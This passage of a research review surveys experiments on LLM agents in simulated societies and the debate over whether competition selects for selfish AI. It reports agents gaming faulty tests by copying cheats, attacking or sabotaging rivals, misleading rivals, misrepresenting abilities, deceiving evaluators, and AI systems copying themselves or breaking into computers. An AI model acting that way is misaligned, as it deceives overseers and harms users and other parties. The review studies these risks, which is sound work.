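The 94% and 4% figures come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and compared several models. With one accepted cheat in view, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when there was none. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 86% cheated with an accepted cheat in view and 9% without one, while for GPT-5.6 Terra the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The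 ranking of models may depend on the setting, however. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Some agents cheated in the first round, before they had any examples to copy. The rate was 33% among team members and 7% among agents that worked alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

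Agents were more likely to copy cheats that had been accepted, but they also copied rejected ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Payoff-biased imitation alone would not predict the copying of rejected cheats, because they had not worked for the agents' teammates.

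Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that a cheat had passed. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about a cheat recorded as having passed.

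## Selfish and cooperative language-model agents competing to survive

In Willis and colleagues' study, users copied whatever earned more, and selfish instructions usually spread. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used births and deaths instead of copying. Its language-model agents lived as hunter-gatherers, and the selfish ones died out in 16 of 20 runs.

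The agents come in four kinds, which follow the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that moral concern can widen from oneself to one's family and then to everyone:

- Selfish agents try to live long and have many children, but do nothing for them. They may lie, rob and fight.
- Kin-focused agents look after their relatives and may harm anyone else.
- Reciprocal agents help others who also cooperate, and may fight those who don't.
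- Universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even in revenge.

Each run starts with two agents of each kind and lasts up to 80 steps. The researchers wrote the agents' dispositions into the prompts, and children inherit their parent's kind without mutation, so the runs show which kinds spread or die out but not how selfishness emerges.

### Food, robbery and children

An agent starts with 20 health points, can hold up to 40, and dies when it runs out of points or reaches age 20. The founders are already 10 years old, so a kind can last the whole run only through its descendants.

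Agents lose health over time and restore it mainly by eating. A plant gives 3 points, and an agent can gather three plants at once without risk. A prey animal gives about 13 points, but killing one in a single round usually takes about four hunters. Each hunter loses 1 point, and one that misses loses another 4. The hunter that strikes the last blow gets all the points from the prey and decides whether to share them.

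Zhou and colleagues built in a modest reward for teamwork. If four hunters split the animal equally, each gets 3.25 points, little more than from one plant. Hunting probably matters most when the plants have run out. In the hunts they examined, the agent that made the kill usually didn't share in proportion to each hunter's contribution.

Robbery pays poorly. It succeeds with probability

0.6 + 0.4 tanh(d/5),

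kept between 0.1 and 0.9, where d is the robber's advantage in physical ability. All agents have the same ability, so the chance is 60%. A successful robber takes 3 points, and every attempt costs 1, so the average gain is 0.8 points. An agent that finds three plants gets 9.

Selfish agents also had a handicap unrelated to how they treated strangers, because their prompt ruled out feeding their children. A parent loses 10 points to have a child, which starts life with only 3 and usually needs food from someone else. Zhou and colleagues chose this definition because a selfish agent that cared for its children would have been hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one. Under it, an agent that robbed strangers to feed its family would have counted as kin-focused, even though it is selfish by the behavioural definition, but in practice only the selfish agents robbed anyone.

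### Who was left at the end

Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation with GPT-5-mini in four settings. In the scarce setting, they halved the abundance of food. In another, agents had one round instead of two for talking and other social actions before each round of gathering and hunting. In the last, they hid the labels that otherwise showed agents each other's kind. For each kind, the table counts the runs that ended with at least one agent of that kind alive. Several kinds could survive the same run.

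| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden labels | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs with ordinary food and a quarter of those with half as much. This gives no sign that scarcity helped or hurt them, though there were too few runs to rule out a moderate effect either way. The change was clearer among the other kinds of agent, with kin-focused agents surviving most often when food was ordinary and never when it was scarce.

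A family that died out in the setting with less time to talk suggests why. A kin-focused parent with 15 points had a child, which left it with 5. It gave the child 2 of these, couldn't find enough plants to recover, and starved. The child died soon afterwards, though nobody had attacked either of them. A parent in the scarce setting would give up the same points to have and feed a child, with less food around to replace them. If it helps only relatives, it may also have no allies to help it.

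Less time to talk also made hunting harder. In one run, a universal agent proposed a joint hunt, but the group had no second round to settle who would take part. Four agents then attacked the same animal without an agreement, and in three of the attacks the hunters only lost health.

In an earlier run of this setting, which used GPT-4.1-mini, selfish agents took over. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the other agents spending too long negotiating while the selfish ones looked for food. Selfish agents survived in only one of the four later runs. Those runs used a different model, so we can't tell whether the first result was due to chance or to GPT-4.1-mini.

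### How selfish agents treated each other

In one of the scarce runs, the two selfish agents helped to destroy each other. At step 1, a reciprocal agent read the labels and proposed that the group eliminate both once it had built up its health. At step 2, one selfish agent attacked the other without provocation, reducing it from 20 points to 14. In its written reasoning, the attacker described the other agent as a competitor for reproduction, "same type, most dangerous." It kept attacking through step 9.

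The victim never hit back. It spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with the cooperative agents, which ignored it. A kin-focused agent killed it at step 10, and at step 15 the reciprocal and kin-focused agents killed the original attacker. Neither selfish agent left any offspring.

An agent that attacks loses 1 point and gets no food. West and colleagues classify an act that harms both sides as spite, unless the attacker gains later from having one fewer competitor. Here, any such gain would have been close to a public good, because the selfish attacker would have shared it with every agent still alive, including those planning to kill it.

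*On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons* (2021) describes a more constructive way for selfish agents to work against other selfish agents, in which they can pressure others to cooperate while defecting themselves. Suppose that cooperating costs 2 and exerting pressure costs 0.5. Each neighbour that exerts pressure imposes a cost of 1 on an agent that defects and a further cost of 1 on an agent that doesn't exert pressure. An agent's total costs are then as follows.

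| Neighbours exerting pressure | Defects, exerts no pressure | Defects, exerts pressure (hypocrite) | Cooperates and exerts pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With one such neighbour, an agent does best by being a hypocrite. As hypocrites multiply, each agent faces more pressure, and cooperation becomes the better choice. Hypocrites can therefore help a population move from general defection to cooperation, though only for some combinations of costs. The selfish hunter-gatherers could not change in this way because the researchers had fixed their dispositions, so attacks could remove them but not make them cooperative.

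Zhou and colleagues stress that the selfish prompt doesn't tell agents to attack each other, and that nobody scripted the plan to eliminate them. But other instructions made conflict more likely by preparing agents to notice and punish cheating. They told agents that the labels were a reliable guide to character, and the template for each agent's memory had entries for free riders, unfair sharing and plans for retaliation. An agent that had waited three steps for its share of an animal was supposed to start planning revenge.

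### When agents have to judge each other

Hiding the labels let selfish agents join groups and have children before others noticed that they never shared, so their families lasted about 30 steps longer. Other agents eventually shut them out of hunts, and they starved. No selfish agents survived in any of the four runs.

When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to infer each agent's disposition from its actions, it identified selfish agents fairly reliably, assigning an average probability of 91% to the correct answer for these agents.

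Universal agents did best when labels were hidden, surviving in all four runs. They didn't need to work out who deserved help, and since they never fought, others had little reason to mistake them for a threat. Reciprocal agents punish cheats, and in an earlier run with hidden labels, others often mistook this punishment for selfishness and excluded or attacked them. Agents that didn't judge others had an advantage when judging took time and led to mistakes, though judging was useful when it was easy.

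In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues let agents choose partners. They combined the four dispositions with three levels of physical strength and ran each of the 144 possible pairings ten times. Universal agents invited everyone. The other three kinds, including selfish agents, preferred reciprocal and universal partners to kin-focused and selfish ones. If these preferences determine who hunts together, cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which is the condition for altruism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

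### Agents that pay for their own thinking

In the hunter-gatherer world, thinking is free. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for every token, or piece of text, that they generated. An agent that used T tokens paid

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, where S is the size of its model. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45.

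Each group had five agents, all on small models: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. Hansen and colleagues instructed agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive condition and the whole group's energy in the cooperative condition. They ran each condition five times, with 30 rounds per run. Group membership was fixed and agents did not reproduce, so neither competitive nor cooperative behaviour could spread by selection.

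Competitive agents never donated in the main experiment. The three smaller models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones shut down after an average of 14.0 and 5.2 rounds. In the cooperative condition, the smaller models gave energy to revive the larger ones, which then lasted 19.2 and 10.4 rounds, but some donors ran out of energy. Across all five agents, total active rounds rose only from about 109 to 112, out of a possible 150.

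The donations were also inefficient, because agents instructed to maximise the group's energy gave it to the members that wasted the most. The largest model gained only about 0.36 units for every unit it used. Under competition, the three smaller models gained more than they used, but under cooperation none of the five did.

### Half as many jobs

Hansen and colleagues then cut the number of questions from 12 to 6 per round and expected the agents to struggle. Total active rounds fell only to about 106 under competition and 108 under cooperation. The three smaller competitive agents still never shut down. Competitive agents still didn't donate, and the most generous cooperative agent spent 24% of its actions on donations, down from 29%.

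This shortage was mild, since there were still six questions for five agents, and only three agents remained after the larger models shut down. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the shorter list may even have helped by simplifying the choice, as agents spent less energy on deciding. A harsher test would offer fewer questions than agents.

In another experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across all five competitive runs and never in the cooperative ones. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, and an agent instructed to maximise its own energy gained nothing from a rival's loss when there were plenty of other questions, so the rarity of sabotage isn't proof of good will. Leibo and colleagues' apple pickers likewise didn't learn to fight when apples were plentiful.

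Agents could also influence rivals while giving up less, by recommending an action to each of the others before each round. In the competitive condition, agents more often recommended the same question to several others while planning to do something else themselves. If two agents follow such advice and both solve an 800-unit question, each gets 400, while the adviser doesn't have to split its own reward. Some competitive agents also asked for donations, although the others had no reason to give any.

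Both conditions used the same models and questions, so the difference in their recommendations probably comes from the goal rather than from bad planning by small models. Agents were also more likely to follow their own recommendations when competing.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. The simulation resembles Sugarscape, a classic 1996 model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The prompt listed the rules, including that agents die when they run out of energy and that they can share energy or kill other agents to take theirs.

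In populations of up to 60 with abundant energy, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared and kept trying to reproduce.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it with the ordinary prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

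| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, ordinary prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
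| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so they probably come from about six trials each. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with one prompt and in one with the other.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to a survival instinct that the models learned from human writing. This is hard to accept as a general account, because one extra sentence can remove most of GPT-4o's attacks. The attacks therefore depend on how the model interprets the situation as well as on hunger. A single sentence also greatly changed how Rehm's starving fishers voted on whether to expel themselves.

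The experiment is also weak evidence about scarcity, because the abundant and empty worlds differed in the number of agents as well as in food. An attack could not keep an agent alive for long, either. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit per step, so two agents with 20 units each live about 20 steps. If one kills the other at the start and takes everything, it lives about 40 steps, but the total time lived by the two agents is the same.

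### Raising the cost of staying alive

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied hardship in finer steps. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food, traded and fought on a small grid. Each agent had to use up a fixed amount of food per turn, called the upkeep, or die. Eight food sites together produced 24 units per turn, which limited how many agents the grid could feed.

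| Upkeep per turn | Agents the food could support | Alive at the end | Trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 3 and 4 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 1 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, as human performance does in the psychological law the paper is named after. However, the peak of 29 trades comes from a single run, and trades drop at the highest upkeep mostly because agents die early. As a share of all actions, trades rose from less than 2% at the lowest upkeep (2) to about 4% at the highest (7), while attacks fell from about 12% or 13% to 9%.

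None of the worlds had enough food for all sixteen agents, so the study can't show what happens when scarcity first appears, but it shows that agents can fight heavily without extreme hunger.

### Useful partners and visible neighbours

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked many times in Pasichnyk's world, while the two Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's test never attacked. Different versions of a model may behave differently, but the available actions also differed. An attack wounded its target in Pasichnyk's world and killed it in Masumori and Ikegami's test.

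How agents treat each other also depends on what they have to offer. A hunter needs partners for the next hunt, but in a world with no food, a neighbour is useful only for the energy it still holds. Pasichnyk also tried a version in which upkeep was low and agents needed a partner's consent to reproduce. They made no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the ordinary world at the same upkeep. But this was one run on a smaller grid, with fewer turns and a new option to send messages, so the need for partners is only one possible explanation.

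Agents can become more aggressive when they know more about each other. In 96 runs of a game in which agents share a resource that can run out, Bhandary and colleagues varied whether agents could see how much their neighbours had. When they could, attacks nearly tripled, but the average survival rate stayed the same (55%), and agents coexisted in roughly twice as many runs. They also left 22.6% of the shared resource intact, compared with 3.5% when they couldn't see their neighbours' stocks. Perhaps agents that were attacking, or recovering from attacks, had less opportunity to harvest. More aggression also went together with a healthier resource in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where agents removed rivals from the game.

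## Selection by bankruptcy, and the argument that competition breeds selfish AI

Hansen and colleagues charged their agents for every token but did not replace agents that shut down. Companies can drop AI systems that lose money and copy ones that make a profit, so whatever is profitable can spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that such competition is likely to make the most influential AI agents selfish. Critics have replied mainly with analogies to dogs, aircraft and viruses. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues tested a small part of the argument by letting language-model agents go bankrupt.

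### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, also defines selfishness by behaviour. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, mainly people. This definition is broad enough that an AI that puts someone out of work often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control.

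The argument has four steps:

- AI agents will differ from each other, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more widely than others. This meets Lewontin's conditions for selection.
- Companies and countries that compete with each other will adopt whatever works best, and will supervise it less and less.
- Agents that are willing to act against people's interests will often do better than agents that are not.
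- The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks supports the third step by comparing an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. An agent can also spread by seeming more useful than it is, or by becoming so important to a business that nobody dares to switch it off.

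The evidence for the second step is historical. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but developers have since moved to neural networks that even they do not fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. But a system can be hard to understand and still behave well, so the change does not show that the newer systems are more selfish.

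### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, has the general tendency towards selfishness that Hendrycks relies on.

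By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI weapons.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution because developers borrow ideas from rivals and make large changes at once. This objection seems weaker, because selfish instructions spread in most of Willis and colleagues' games even though users copied strangers instead of inheriting from parents.

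Competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute this to better engineering, regulation and passengers' demand for safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

These examples convincingly answer the claim that selection makes AI selfish whatever people choose, but they are less reassuring about what people will choose. Passengers care about crashes because they could be in one. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, people also controlled which assistants spread, but much of the harm from a selfish assistant fell on other users. Breeders can produce selfish agents if they benefit from the selfishness.

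The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Boudry and Friederich call an advanced AI selfish if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals. An assistant that overloads a shared service for its user's benefit has no such goal, but it is selfish by the behavioural definition. Boudry and Friederich's argument is stronger against the claim that AI will evolve a survival drive than against the claim that harmful behaviour will spread.

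### Traits that breeders can't see

Breeders can select only for what they can observe. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. If deceiving the evaluators raises a program's score, selection favours deception as well as real ability.

Suppose an honest program with an ability of 8 competes with a deceptive one with an ability of 6 that seems 3 points better than it is. The evaluators score them 8 and 9, so the deceptive program's successors get more computing power. A program with an ability of 8 that also seems 3 points better than it is would do better still. Harris proves that scores converge to the highest reachable value if they have an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked"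 copy, which goes on reproducing the same design. Without such assumptions, scores can fall over time.

Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfish aims to survive selection must already have them, so deception can't explain where those aims came from. This is a good reply to stories about scheming AIs, but Harris's result doesn't require any aims. A program only has to mislead its evaluators, and it can do that without planning to, as the Lausanne robots did with each other.

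In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which has made deception a disadvantage so far. This can be true only of deception the companies notice.

### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. One of their ecosystem examples is Ray's Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody selected for them. But they doubt that breeding will keep AI under control, because the intelligence that developers select for might help AI escape, unlike milk yield and other traits that farmers bred for in animals.

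Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring, because an agent that writes and runs code has many more ways to get around a restriction than a chess program, which can only choose moves.

Müller and colleagues also point out that when a model is free to download, many people can copy and modify it, and some will select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs without central control, and their different tastes produced different breeds. His answer depends on tastes differing, because if most buyers want the same thing, such as a low price, their separate choices will all select for the same traits.

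In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can test only the outward behaviour of complex AI systems, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. But a breeder's mistake usually affected only a few animals at first, whereas a company can release a faulty model to millions of users at once.

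The two sides largely agree about AI systems that reproduce without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. If self-copying systems did meet them, trying to remove the copies could favour those that are hard to remove. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to how antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

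Boudry accepts this danger and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close such a situation is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI system is evolvable enough to need controls.

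### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which selection depended on money. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each error, and the other charged them 1 for each token they generated. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments or charges.

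| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents removed | Bankrupt ones | Bankrupt ones | Two at random per round |
| Prompts copied from | Five most profitable | Five most profitable | Any agent |
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lines left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

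At first, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. In the market with fines, an agent with 37% accuracy paid an average of 315 units per round in fines and lost 215 overall. In the token market, an agent that used 309 tokens per round lost 209. At either rate, the starting balance would last about five rounds. By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines was earning about 70 units per round, while the average agent in the token market was still losing 60.

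The evolved prompts match these incentives. Where errors led to fines, prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens cost money, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

No agent worked out that staying silent was profitable. The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy, no feedback, and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce undesirable behaviour without anyone intending it.

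### What the neutral condition was for

Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change in their agents' generosity came from selection and how much from the models' rewriting. The Price equation, which Harris derives for a population that reproduces in generations, shows how a neutral condition helps to separate the two:

change in average trait = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change from parent to offspring.

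Here z is the trait, such as accuracy, f is an agent's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term gives more weight to parents that leave more copies. In the neutral condition, accuracy had no effect on which agents left copies, so the covariance should average zero and any consistent change must come from the rewriting.

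Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition. The increase was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that the model tended to write prompts that encouraged more careful work. If so, comparing only the first and last rounds overstates the effect of fining errors and understates the effect of charging for tokens. If the effects of selection and rewriting add up, selection raised accuracy by about 28 percentage points in the market that fined errors and lowered it by about 56 in the market that charged for tokens. These estimates are rough, partly because accuracy can't rise above 100%.

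By the last round, accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy in the neutral condition. Token use also differed significantly from the neutral condition in the token market, but not in the market with fines, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise in token use in the market with fines to selection.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalised it

The token market lowered accuracy by favouring shorter answers, which tended to be less accurate, rather than by rewarding wrong answers. A model that can't use a calculator does better at long multiplication if it writes out the steps, and each step uses tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so the link came from how the model works, not from selection.

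Harris suggests that objective criteria would reduce the risk of selecting for deception. The number of tokens is objective, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. An objective criterion protects only what it measures and whatever happens to improve with it.

Charging for tokens need not have this result if agents are also fined enough for errors. The agents that evolved under fines used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market, but their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. Under both charges, they would make more profit if the fine for an error exceeded the charge for about 337 tokens (283/0.84). Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both charges as a follow-up. They also expect agents that do poor work to fare worse where customers check it, though customers often can't or don't.

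### How one founder's descendants took over

In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. On average, the largest family made up 93% of the final population, compared with 47% under fines and 32% in the neutral condition.

Some families die out by chance even without selection, as the neutral condition shows. That condition replaced about as many agents as the token market, nearly 50 per run, but an average of 6.7 founding families survived. The frequent bankruptcies in the token market therefore can't fully explain why families died out there.

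The way each market ranked its agents probably mattered more. Under fines, an agent with no errors earned the maximum of 100 units per round, so agents from several families could tie for first place. In the token market, every token saved improved an agent's rank, so a family with short answers could hold most of the top five places and supply most of the new prompts. The market with fines also replaced only about 19 agents per run, which gave any one family fewer chances to expand.

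### Poor service without rivals

Pilgrim and colleagues write that cheap agents with useless answers resemble selfish agents in Hendrycks's sense. Such agents are like a business that cuts its costs at its customers' expense, although the experiment had no actual customers. The experiment provides no evidence of selfishness towards other agents, because the agents never traded, communicated or competed for the same job, and one agent's short answer did not reduce what any other agent earned. It shows that selection can favour cheap, poor service, but it can't show whether selection would favour agents that exploit or sabotage each other.

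Selection by bankruptcy also falls between breeding and blind selection. People set the payment rules, but during a run nobody chose which agents to keep based on their answers. A breeder who wanted correct sums would have rejected the silent calculators.

The researchers did not vary how much agents earned per answer, so the effect of scarcity is unknown. In this design, though, agents were removed because they ran out of money. If each answer had earned 400 units instead of 100, an agent that used 309 tokens would have gained 91 units per round, and far fewer agents would have gone bankrupt. Most of the original prompts might have survived, and accuracy might have fallen much less.

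Agents did compete directly in an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), which Pilgrim and colleagues cite. They bid against each other for contracts, and began to misrepresent their abilities and win more work. But each agent rewrote its own instructions after reflecting on its results, so the dishonesty came from individual learning, not from dishonest agents replacing honest ones.
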